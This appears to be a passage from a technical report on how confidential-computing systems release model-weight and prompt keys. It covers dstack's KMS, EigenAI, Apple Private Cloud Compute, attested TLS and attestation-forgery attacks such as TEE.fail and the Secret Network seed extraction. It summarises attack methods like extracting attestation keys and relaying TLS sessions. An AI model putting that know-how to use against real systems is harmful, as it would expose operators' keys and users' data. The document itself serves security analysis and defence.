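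KMS nodes admit one another in much the same way. In the design by Zhou and colleagues, the first node generates the root key at random. Later nodes can join only if they appear in the shared contract and pass the first node's attestation check. Phala's *Run a dstack-kms CVM on GCP* has the operator register even the first node's measurements before that node creates its keys.

The KMS also has to read the current contents of the contracts, often through an outside company that answers queries about the blockchain. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that a dishonest provider could make the KMS accept unapproved software. Phala recommends querying several providers. Its Google Cloud guide also offers a light client, a small program that checks the answers cryptographically.

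According to Phala's *Deploying with Onchain KMS*, customers of Phala's hosting service get the company's centralised KMS unless they select another.

### The root is copied, not split

Zhou and colleagues report building two versions of dstack-KMS. In the simpler one, every node has the whole root key, so the service survives as long as one node does. The other uses Shamir's secret sharing, a threshold scheme. To split a secret *s* among five nodes so that any three can recover it, the scheme picks random numbers *a* and *b* and defines a curve:

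*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Node 1 receives *f*(1), node 2 receives *f*(2), and so on, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Any three of these points determine the curve, which gives *s* = *f*(0). Two points fit one curve for every possible value of *s*, so someone who steals two shares learns nothing about *s*. With multi-party computation (MPC), the nodes can derive application keys from their shares without reassembling the root anywhere.

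The deployed software doesn't seem to split the root key. In its threat model, Phala calls the key "currently a single point of trust" inside the KMS's TEE, and both that document and Phala's *Glossary* describe MPC as planned. According to *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, the KMS in an earlier Phala network also relied on TEEs and had no MPC yet. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still assumes a trustworthy KMS in a separate TEE. Zhou and colleagues may have built a working prototype of the split version, but a customer should assume that each KMS node holds the complete root key.

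This weakens one of the paper's main claims. Zhou and colleagues say they use TEEs to show which KMS program is running, not to secure the keys. That could be true of the split version, but with copies, anyone who can read one KMS node's memory has every application's keys.

Rotation is also more limited without shares. Zhou and colleagues propose two kinds. In the first, the nodes replace their shares but keep the same root, for example by adding a new random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0. Old shares then don't combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share in January and two in June can't recover the root if the nodes replaced their shares in March. In the second, the nodes replace the root itself and keep both roots valid while applications re-encrypt their data.

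Phala's *Key Management Protocol* describes another method that works with a copied root, which is to change an input to the key derivation, such as a period number. This produces new keys, and the KMS can stop sending them to an inference server that an attacker has taken over. This doesn't help if the attacker has the root, because they can compute the new keys too.

### What the audit found

Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They didn't review dstack-KMS and recommended a separate audit, but several of their findings concern software that key release depends on.

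The most direct attack exploits the KMS in the project's test setup. A malicious host could add a start-up script to an application's configuration, and the script would run with full privileges inside the confidential machine. This changed the configuration hash, but the test KMS never checked the hash against a list of allowed hashes, so it still released the original keys, which the script could then send out. A KMS that checks the application's contract would refuse to release the keys, so the danger is that someone copies the test setup into production. Phala responded by expanding its documentation.

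The attestation library also failed to check for revoked certificates. zkSecurity found certificates on Intel's revocation list that had been revoked because their keys were compromised. A KMS using the library could have accepted an attestation from a machine with one of those certificates. Phala added the missing check.

The configuration hash prevents a container's program from being swapped only if the configuration file gives each container's exact hash. zkSecurity also showed that if the file instead names a container by a movable label such as "latest", whoever controls the container registry can put a different program behind the label without changing the file or its hash. This contradicts Phala's assurance to customers that "You cannot sneak a new image under an old allowlisted hash". Phala agreed to make exact hashes mandatory in its guidance for production, but the people who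 approve a configuration should check for them themselves.

zkSecurity's only high-severity finding was that Phala had built the start-up firmware in a version that trusts the host. Phala switched to the version designed for a hostile host.

### EigenAI's key shares

EigenAI also splits its key, though for a narrower purpose. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which an operator runs a model, encrypts the request and answer to an application's public key, and publishes the result. The service fixes the GPU type and software so that repeating a request gives exactly the same output. Anyone who doubts an answer can demand a rerun, and a committee of verifiers then needs to decrypt the request.

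Share holders keep the matching private key as a *t*-of-*n* split. A rerun proceeds as follows:

1. Each verifier on the committee starts a TEE with the approved software.
2. The TEE sends its attestation to the share holders. Each holder checks the attestation and releases its share only if the TEE passes.
3. The TEE combines *t* shares and rebuilds the private key in its memory.
4. The TEE decrypts the request and runs the model again. The verifier votes on whether the new output matches the published one byte for byte.

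After step 3, the whole key is in one machine's memory, so an attacker who can read that memory gets the key, however many shares the designer required. Each verifier rebuilds the key, so a committee of ten creates ten complete copies. The key belongs to the application rather than to one request, so a thief could decrypt every published record encrypted to it. The threshold protects the key in storage, but during a rerun its secrecy depends on the weakest verifier's TEE.

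The designer could avoid this with threshold decryption. Each share holder would use its share to compute a partial result for one encrypted message, and the TEE would combine the partial results into the decrypted message without holding the private key. This would suit weights well. As with AWS KMS, a server would get only the weight key it requested, but the wrapping key would never exist in one place. The holders would have to take part in every decryption, which is easy for a few server starts a day but much harder for millions of prompts.

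EigenCompute, EigenLabs' service for running other applications in TEEs, has a KMS that could split derivation in a similar way. EigenLabs' *EigenCompute KMS* describes nodes that jointly generate a master key and use each application's ID as its public key. In the usual form of this scheme, each node combines its share of the master key with the ID, and the application's TEE turns the partial results into its own private key, so no machine needs the whole master key. EigenLabs says about two-thirds of the operators would have to collude to get a private key, the service survives the loss of up to a third, and the nodes replace their shares regularly.

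EigenLabs runs all the nodes in its key service, so splitting the service among them doesn't protect customers from the company, just as a vote among Microsoft's own employees doesn't protect customers from Microsoft. An earlier version of EigenLabs' *EigenCompute KMS* described a single node in Google's cloud. The later version describes several, and EigenLabs planned to add outside operators in the third quarter of 2026. EigenLabs' *Security and Trust Model* acknowledges that at this stage the company has access to KMS keys and could in theory decrypt customers' settings.

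A company can involve an outsider in key release without using a blockchain. Google's Privacy Sandbox, an advertising project, split a decryption key between two coordinators, and a TEE had to obtain both parts. A single coordinator couldn't read the data, but it could stop the service.

### The chances of outage and theft

Suppose that each node has a 1% chance of being down when a server requests a key and a 1% chance that an attacker has broken into it. Suppose also that all these events are independent. If *p* is the chance for one node, the chance that at least *k* of *n* nodes fail is:

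P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* nodes from *n*. A thief needs *t* shares, so *k* = *t* for exposure. An outage happens when fewer than *t* nodes remain, so *k* = *n* − *t* + 1. For any three of five shares, *k* is 3 in both cases:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

| Arrangement | Chance of outage | Chance of exposure |
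|---|---|---|
| One node | 1% | 1% |
| Five full copies | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Two shares, both needed | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five shares, any three needed | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Six shares, any four needed | About 1 in 51,000 | About 1 in 6.8 million |

Keeping a copy of the key on each of five nodes almost eliminates outages but makes theft nearly five times as likely as with one node. Splitting the key into five shares and requiring any three makes both outages and theft about a thousand times less likely than with one node. Requiring four of six shares, which matches EigenLabs' two-thirds rule, makes theft much less likely still but causes about twice as many outages as three of five.

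These figures are far too optimistic because nodes don't fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a flaw that exposes every node at once. That is about 100 times the calculated risk for three of five shares, so the total risk is roughly 0.1%. Moving to four of seven shares would cut the calculated risk to about 1 in 3 million but leave the total risk almost unchanged.

The nodes in these systems have much of their hardware and code in common. The dstack project supports Intel TDX but does not yet support AMD's equivalent, though it plans to, so one flaw in TDX could affect every node. Share holders also usually run the same verification code. If one holder accepts a forged attestation, the others probably will too, and the attacker can collect enough shares without breaking into any holder's machine. Researchers have already forged attestations against dstack. The missing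 revocation check that zkSecurity found would have affected every node that used the library in the same way.

An operator planning to add a sixth or seventh node would probably gain more by making the existing five less alike. One node could run on AMD hardware and another could keep its key share in an HSM. The nodes could also have different administrators and, ideally, a second verifier written by another team. This setup takes more work to maintain, and key release could stop if one verifier accepts an update that another rejects.

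### Governing release by contract

The holders also share a release policy, so an attacker who can change the contract doesn't need to steal any shares.

The simplest arrangement in Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* has one administrator whose changes take effect immediately. Phala recommends this only for development and testing. It has the same weakness as an editable AWS key policy, except that using it to steal keys leaves a public record. The contract's owner can also replace its code, so customers have to trust the owner as well as the published rules.

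For production, Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends adding a multisig and a timelock, neither of which is part of dstack. The multisig is a blockchain account that acts only when enough people sign. Phala suggests five to seven signers from at least two organisations and a threshold of at least two-thirds, such as four of six. The timelock holds an approved change for 24 to 72 hours before anyone can carry it out.

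Like Azure's ledger, the blockchain keeps a record of a malicious update even if the developer quickly restores the honest version. A timelock also delays the update, whereas a change on Azure's ledger can take effect as soon as it is recorded. If someone is watching the blockchain, users can stop sending prompts before the malicious version gets any keys. But they can't withdraw data already encrypted under the application's keys, and the malicious version will be able to decrypt it unless someone with the power to cancel the update does so.

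Four signers can still approve anything if they collude or if someone steals their signing devices. Requiring signers from two organisations doesn't help much if five of the six work for one of them. A model owner should count how many independent employers and device storage sites an attacker would have to compromise, and make sure that no single organisation can reach the threshold.

The delay also slows urgent fixes. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday morning that an approved image leaks weights, and the signers vote by noon to remove it. With a 48-hour timelock, the KMS keeps releasing keys to that image until noon on Wednesday, and attackers can see from the pending change which image to target. Phala says the timelock can't be skipped even in an emergency. Operators could shut down the KMS sooner, but this would also stop healthy applications from starting. With three-of-five shares,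 any three holders could stop release by refusing to take part.

A timelock could delay recovery even from an ordinary hardware failure. dstack's application contract lists approved machines as well as software, so a server that moves to an unlisted machine can't get its keys until the owner approves the new machine, which could take days under a timelock. The owner can list spare machines in advance or set the contract to accept any machine. Accepting any machine is riskier for weights, because it lets an attacker use hardware in a location they choose.

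A better rule would require the full vote and delay to add an image, but let two or three signers remove one immediately. Those signers could also stop the application, and restoring an image they removed by mistake would take the full delay. This still seems worthwhile for valuable weights, because the owner can recover from a two-day outage but can't recall stolen weights.

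## Keys made on the inference server: Apple Private Cloud Compute and direct release

A designer can omit the shared key service for prompts instead of spreading it over several operators. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, each server has its own key. The user's device selects which servers can read a request.

### How the device chooses its servers

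Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Each chip includes a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards the server's private key and, according to Apple, prevents anyone from copying or extracting it. A request goes through these steps:

1. The device asks Apple's load balancer for servers and receives a small group that are likely to be free.
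2. The device checks that each server has a valid certificate and that its attested measurements match a release in a public log.
3. The device encrypts the request with a key *P*, then encrypts *P* separately to the public key of each server that passed.
4. The message travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple. A single-use token shows that the device may use the service without identifying the user.
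5. One server recovers *P* with its private key, decrypts the request, runs the model and deletes the data after answering.

Step 3 is envelope encryption again, with one wrapped copy of *P* for each server. This limits what a thief gains by breaking into one server. If the device encrypts each request to *k* of the fleet's *N* servers, chosen at random, the thief can decrypt *k*/*N* of all requests. With 1,000 servers and groups of five, that is 0.5%. By contrast, one of Azure's GPU machines may hold a private key that decrypts requests sent to any of them. The thief also can't easily target a particular user, because the load balancer doesn't know whose request it is handling.

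### Where the release decision went

PCC needs no key broker because no server has to request a prompt key. The other parts of key-release logic still exist, and Apple controls all of them.

| Part | Location in PCC | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Code on the user's device | Apple, through software updates |
| Release policy | A rule in the same code, requiring a valid certificate and a logged release | Apple, through software updates |
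| Reference values | Measurements in the public log | Apple, which can add releases but can't secretly remove them |
| List of approved machines | A certificate for each server | Several Apple teams, with an outside observer |
| Key store | Each server's Secure Enclave | The chip, which Apple designs |

Apple has published source code for some of the checks. SecurityWeek lists CloudAttestation, which validates a server's attestation, and Thimble, which enforces the log requirement on the device.

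Someone at Apple who wanted to read prompts would have to release malicious server software, certify a tampered server or weaken the check on devices. The measurements of any malicious server software would have to appear in the public log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, so researchers might have only a hash to examine while the software was already handling prompts. Like Azure's ledger, the log makes abuse hard to hide but doesn't prevent it.

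Certifying a tampered server would take more people. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre before it gets a certificate.

The log covers server software, so it wouldn't reveal a weakened check on the device. However, users already have to trust Apple's device software, because it handles the prompt before encrypting it. The design therefore suits a company that also supplies the device. An AI company whose users use a web browser would have to send the checking code with the page, and could change it on any visit.

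In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client on macOS and iOS and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol and validates the servers' attestations. They had to work from compiled programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code and outsiders can't reproduce its builds.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that the servers don't check everything Apple says they do. In the published source code, a server verifies the signature on a long-lived token that proves the device may use PCC. But when they overwrote that signature with zeros, the server still accepted the request. They could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. These faults don't expose prompts, because the tokens control who may use the service rather than who can decrypt. But the faults show that reading the source code isn't enough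 to establish what the running servers check.

Researchers have found more ordinary bugs too. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in PCC.

Some of the release decision has since moved from the device to the servers. The revised contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas tracks, has a chapter on "transitive trust", which means that one server validates another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. This is useful when a task needs several servers, but a mistake in the first server's checking code could send the prompt to a machine that the device would have rejected.

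Apple can also stop the service for everyone or for one device. Apple can stop issuing tokens, and the relay's operator can block traffic. Dittmar and colleagues reached a limit after about 1,000 requests with one long-lived token, and found that Apple sometimes disabled such tokens for a month or two.

### What changed on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple still publishes the programs for inspection. Key release differs in three ways.

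The first difference is that a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys, because Google's servers have no Apple Secure Enclave. An attacker who takes over the model server therefore shouldn't get the private key. Microsoft's separate key service has the same advantage. Apple doesn't specify whether each server has its own key machine or several servers share one. If they share one, a break-in on that machine would expose more requests than a break-in on one of Apple's own servers.

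Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. An attacker who buys a genuine Intel server and installs the approved software could produce a plausible attestation, but the machine wouldn't be on the ledger.

Finally, where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who can forge one vendor's evidence would still need to forge the other's. Apple doesn't say which vendors it pairs. If Google's Titan chip is one of the two, Google controls that evidence as well as the building, and protection against Google depends on the other vendor.

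In a related objection to Apple's original design, *OpenPcc* (2026) questions guarantees rooted in Apple's own chip when Apple also operates the service. The new servers partly address this because Intel, NVIDIA and Google now supply the hardware, but they don't reduce Apple's control over the software or the device. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users had fewer of them.

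### Where per-server keys fall short

Per-server keys suit prompts because the device encrypts each prompt just before sending it. A model owner usually encrypts the weights long before a particular server starts, so each new server still needs the weight key. Apple mostly avoided this problem by running its own models on its own servers. It faces the problem again on Google's servers, but its announcement covers user data and doesn't mention hiding the weights from Google.

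Per-server keys also work badly for anything the service has to remember. PCC servers replace their storage keys at every reboot, which makes old data unreadable. The security guide now describes an agent that can hold a multi-turn conversation but keeps only limited information between requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes plans to give Google's own confidential AI service a persistent memory that users can reach from several devices.

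Such a memory needs a key that lasts longer than any one server. The user's devices could hold the key and encrypt it to a newly attested server for each session, which would leave the user in control of its release. But every device would need a copy, and a user who lost all their devices would lose the memory unless the key was backed up. A key service would be more convenient but would carry all the risks of the earlier designs.

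The last problem is that a server may fail after the device has encrypted a request to it, and no other server can open that copy. Encrypting to a group of servers helps, because the data centre can pass the message to another member. If the whole group is unavailable, the device has to choose new servers and encrypt the request again. This delays a short question by a few seconds, but a long task that was halfway through may have to start over.

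### The client and the owner each release a secret

A weight key doesn't always need a key service either. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service in which two organisations check the same server and each send it their own secret. One is a client with confidential prompts, and the other owns a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a larger model for a task. The larger model is public, and neither organisation trusts the cloud operator that runs the server.

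Both sides first agree on the model, its settings and the server's software. The owner then verifies the server and sends the adapter's key. The server decrypts the adapter in protected memory, checks it and loads it. The client verifies the server separately before sending a prompt. Each party releases its secret only if

CryptoValid ∧ PlatformAllowed ∧ ApplicationAllowed ∧ BindingMatches

where ∧ means "and". In detail:

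- **CryptoValid:** the signatures on the attestation are genuine.
- **PlatformAllowed:** the processor's TDX software and attestation components are up to date according to Intel's current records.
- **ApplicationAllowed:** the recorded boot process and application match what this party approved. Both parties also require Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software.
- **BindingMatches:** the attestation contains a hash of this party's fresh challenge, the server's public key for the connection, the session ID, the party's role, the workload and the boot log.

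Neither party can change the other's conditions or release the other's secret, and either can stop the service by refusing. During the experiments, an automatic update changed three entries in the boot record, and the verifier rejected the server before it got the adapter key, even though Intel's records still showed the platform as up to date. The system failed closed as intended, but this design requires both organisations to approve the new measurements before service can resume.

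Li and colleagues measured the costs on a Google Cloud machine with three public models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From receiving the key to being ready | 9.4 s | 19.2 s | 29.0 s |
| From reboot to being ready | 92–129 s | 147–200 s | 158–182 s |
| Average request | 1.82 s | 6.84 s | 11.07 s |
| Part of the request outside native inference | 0.23 s | 0.27 s | 0.26 s |
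| Median increase over native inference | 14% | 4% | 3% |

The protected service and the unwrapped model produced identical output in every paired test. The quarter of a second includes the connection to a client outside the cloud. On a smaller machine, where Li and colleagues restarted the service 12 times, the time inside the worker was almost the same with and without the protections. The comparison doesn't measure the overhead of TDX itself, because both versions ran in the same TDX machine.

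The bigger drawback is the lack of a GPU. In a separate test of the 8-billion-parameter model, the TDX processor generated about 2 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an NVIDIA H20 in confidential mode generated 72. Li and colleagues didn't use their two-party release on the H20. That would require each party to check the GPU's attestation together with the host's.

Direct release suits an owner with a few long-running servers. The adapter key exists only in the server's memory, so the owner has to verify the server again after every restart. An owner with hundreds of servers would automate this, and the program would be a key broker on the owner's premises.

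### A genuine server at the wrong end of the connection

Li and colleagues send both secrets over attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that a client using some versions of attested TLS can verify a genuine server and still be connected to another machine.

In a diversion attack, the client reaches a different machine from the one it intended, and that machine also passes attestation. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* traces this confusion to ambiguous ideas of what a server's identity is. Attestation shows what software a machine runs, but not necessarily who owns the machine or where it is. In a relay attack, the attestation evidence comes from one machine and the client's data goes to another.

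Relay attacks are possible because TLS uses several keys. During the handshake that opens a connection, the two sides first agree on a shared secret. From it they derive one key for the rest of the handshake and then another for the data. In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection during the handshake. Three tied the evidence to the shared secret, but none tied it to the key that encrypts the data.

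| Affected system | Response by early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | None in Sardar's timeline |
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Security advisory in March |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Security advisory in July |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Acknowledgement in July |
| A Confidential Computing Consortium test project | Developers declared it vulnerable and archived it in July |

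One proposed internet standard was also withdrawn by its authors in July. Sardar considers two newer proposals vulnerable as well. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets such standards, now has a working group on attested connections. Sardar (2026) noted in an April talk that this group is the organisation's first with formal analysis in its charter.

How serious the flaw is depends partly on how an attacker could get a server's temporary TLS key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US vulnerability database's entry for Cocos AI, the attack relies on extracting that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that this would take physical access to the machine, while Sardar maintains that the flaw matters without it. They seem to differ mainly over software bugs, since a bug that leaked the key from protected memory would make physical access unnecessary. Kolga and Albers (2026),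 in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, also treat this key as the weak point. Attestation evidence tied only to a random challenge is worse still, because it isn't tied to any key.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence supports it. Sardar recommends keeping attestation but performing it over the connection after the handshake is complete. Sardar believes this can tie the attestation evidence to the data key, though the seven tests don't prove it.

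A successful attestation check doesn't establish where a secret will go, so anyone who releases secrets over attested TLS should find out which method their software uses. They can also have the client hold back all application data until it has verified the evidence for that session, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes. This design still attests during the handshake, so it needs the same kind of formal analysis. *TEE Anchor* addresses diversion by adding proof of which organisation owns the machine.

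Another precaution is to encrypt the secret itself to a public key in the attestation, as PCC and standard key brokers do, so that a recipient without the private key cannot read it. A broker can reduce the remaining risk by requiring a new key pair for every release.

Li and colleagues' service needs further examination before anyone trusts it with a valuable adapter. Its evidence covers a fresh challenge and the server's public key, a combination that failed in Sardar's tests. That result may not apply here, because the evidence also covers a session ID and the parties open their TLS sessions before sending the challenge. The adapter's owner has more reason to worry than the client, since a misdirected key would expose the adapter permanently and a misdirected prompt would expose only one request.

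## When the wrong machine receives the keys: Secret Network and forged attestations

A key can also reach the wrong machine over a secure connection if an attacker can read the memory of the server that passed attestation, or can forge the attestation. The best-documented case is Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions. It gave the same key to every machine that passed attestation, and several AI services work in a similar way.

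### One seed in every enclave

Secret Network runs smart contracts on encrypted data. The network is maintained by computers called validators. Each has an Intel SGX enclave, and every enclave stores the same secret, the consensus seed. Users encrypt their messages to a public key, and the enclaves decrypt them with a private key derived from the seed. The encrypted messages stay on the blockchain, where anyone can copy them.

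A new node got the seed through a simple form of key release. Its owner installed the software, Intel's online service checked the enclave's attestation, and the enclave received the seed.

In August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some Intel processors that could expose data inside an enclave. Andrew Miller of the University of Illinois and colleagues tested whether it affected Secret Network. They explain on their website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, that they bought a machine with the flaw, registered it using the network's public instructions, and extracted the seed from it. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) quotes Miller saying they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network".

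Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began, along with the contracts' stored data. They couldn't use it to move anyone's money, so the main danger was mass surveillance of users' finances. The researchers proved that they had the live network's seed by signing a message with a key derived from it, then disposed of the key material.

### The registration freeze

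The researchers confirmed the problem on 1 October 2022. On 4 October, Secret Network's developers froze registration by revoking their own credential with Intel's attestation service, so no new machine could get the signed report it needed to join. Processors without the flaw could join again from 2 November.

The freeze came eight weeks after the public disclosure of ÆPIC Leak. During that time, vulnerable machines still passed attestation, although anyone could download code to exploit the flaw. Intel gives computer makers time to distribute a fix before its attestation service rejects unpatched machines. Intel originally planned to start rejecting them in March 2023, seven months after the disclosure, but later moved the date to 29 November 2022.

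The freeze stopped new machines from getting the seed but couldn't remove existing copies. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before 4 October could extract the seed from it months later, without contacting the network. Registering took no special skill, and some operators may have used vulnerable machines without knowing it.

Nobody could establish whether someone else had already taken the seed, because extraction happened entirely on the attacker's own computer and left no trace on the network. A single stolen copy would have been enough to break the network's confidentiality. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. But the operator of a healthy node could have passed the seed to a vulnerable machine without recording anything on the blockchain, so the estimate leaves out anyone who concealed a machine this way.

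Secret Network said that, as far as it knew, no malicious actor had exploited the flaw before the fix. That may well be true, but the network could not have detected a successful theft. It also could not yet replace the seed. Its developers were working on a way to do so, but a new seed would protect only future transactions.

### Where AI services use the same structure

In 2022, Phala published an analysis of why the Intel flaws would not affect its own network. Phala blamed Secret Network's trouble on vulnerable hardware combined with a key shared by all nodes, which made the network's secrecy depend on its least secure machine.

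The same is true of inference servers that all receive one weight key, of the GPU machines that share a prompt key in Microsoft's service, and of dstack's KMS nodes if each holds the whole root key.

Secret Network was an easier target than a typical AI service because it let anyone join with their own hardware and published all its encrypted data. An AI company normally chooses its own servers, and a thief who got the keys would still need recorded traffic or a copy of the encrypted weights. A model on a customer's site is closer to Secret Network, because the customer owns the servers and already has the encrypted weights on its disks.

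Miller and colleagues also used a forged attestation to obtain decryption keys for PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD had to prove that it was running in an SGX enclave before an online service would send it the keys. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from an outdated processor and used them to sign an attestation for a copy of the program running outside SGX. The service accepted the attestation and sent the decryption keys.

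PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, had chosen to accept outdated machines because it couldn't expect people to update their firmware just to watch a film. A model owner may face similar pressure from a customer that is slow to patch its servers.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Requiring up-to-date machines would have stopped the PowerDVD attack, but it didn't stop WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks published in autumn 2025. Both use a small device between a memory module and the motherboard to observe encrypted data on its way to and from memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers could use these repetitions to work out secrets, including the key used to prove that a processor's attestations are genuine.

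WireTap, an attack disclosed on 30 September 2025, works against SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack requires under $1,000 of equipment and takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers attacked four blockchain networks, including Phala's. They also joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received its seed. According to Secret Network, the researchers assured it that they had taken nothing confidential from the live network.

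TEE.fail followed on 28 October and worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. They built the attack equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity*.

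Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign false reports that any unprotected software was running in a TDX machine. They used such reports against two applications built on dstack, including a front end for a language model.

They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine report from a different computer as their own. Adding a GPU check to the release policy therefore doesn't help if nothing reliably ties the GPU to the processor. A model owner would see two valid reports and send the weight key to a machine that protected neither the processor's memory nor the GPU's.

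Chuang and colleagues also obtained Secret Network's master key without forging an attestation, by extracting a node's private key from its enclave. On AMD, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. A KMS that runs in a TEE has the same weakness if an attacker can get to the machine.

### What a correct key service does with a forgery

Suppose a model owner's key broker has no bugs and its policy is exactly right. It receives a forged TDX attestation.

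- The nonce is fresh, because the attacker put the broker's own nonce in the report.
- The signature leads back to Intel's root certificate, because the attacker extracted a genuine key.
- The measurements match the reference values, because the attacker copied the approved ones.
- The release policy allows that workload to have the key.

The broker then encrypts the weight key to the attacker's public key, which is in the report. The broker has followed its rules, and its log shows an ordinary release. Moving the broker to a safer place doesn't prevent this, and neither does splitting the key among several operators if they all accept the same evidence.

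The broker might catch the forgery by checking which chip signed the report. An attacker who has extracted the key from one processor can pose only as that processor, which the model owner may never have used. Most of the useful remedies build on this limit.

### The vendors' reply

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it still considers such physical attacks out of scope after the research. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, so owners of existing servers would gain little even if the vendors changed their minds. The encryption became weaker when Intel moved SGX from personal computers to servers and raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

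Vendors sometimes fix problems outside their stated threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates, released in December 2025, for a different attack that also needs physical access.

The vendors' position is reasonable for servers in a large cloud data centre. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and points out that an attacker would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and leave with the data. A model owner who rents these servers already relies on the provider to keep intruders out.

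Schneier on Security disagrees with the vendors: physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This objection is strongest where the machine's operator is the suspected attacker, as it can be on the many blockchain networks that let anyone join from any location. It also applies to NVIDIA's design for customer sites, which excludes physical attacks from its threat model even though the customer can open the servers.

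Some operators can reasonably say that the attacks don't affect them. Flashbots, which helped develop the Ethereum service BuilderNet, replied that TEE.fail's demonstration used a laboratory instance and that the production system's threat model needed no change. *Physical integrity* lists BuilderNet among the services that already restricted who could run a node.

### Attacks from 2026

The physical attacks have become harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and had to slow the memory down, but the one in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The memory encryption can't detect this because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used the device to switch a confidential machine into debug mode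 and forge attestation reports. It can also interfere with protected machines on AMD.

Two other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, so the vendors can't exclude them on that ground. The first, from Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeats a protection that AMD built against outdated firmware. Each AMD chip has a secret root seed *r*, from which it derives a different signing key for each firmware version *v*. In simplified form, the chip starts from

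*s*(*v*) = H applied 255 − *v* times to *r*

where H is a hash function. Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 20 the result of 235. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't compute the key for version 20. An attacker who has *r* can compute the key for every version.

Shen and Qin extracted *r* from processors of AMD's EPYC Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, ran their own code on the chip's security processor and recovered the seed. They could then sign reports for any firmware version, so a release policy that requires the latest firmware doesn't stop this attack.

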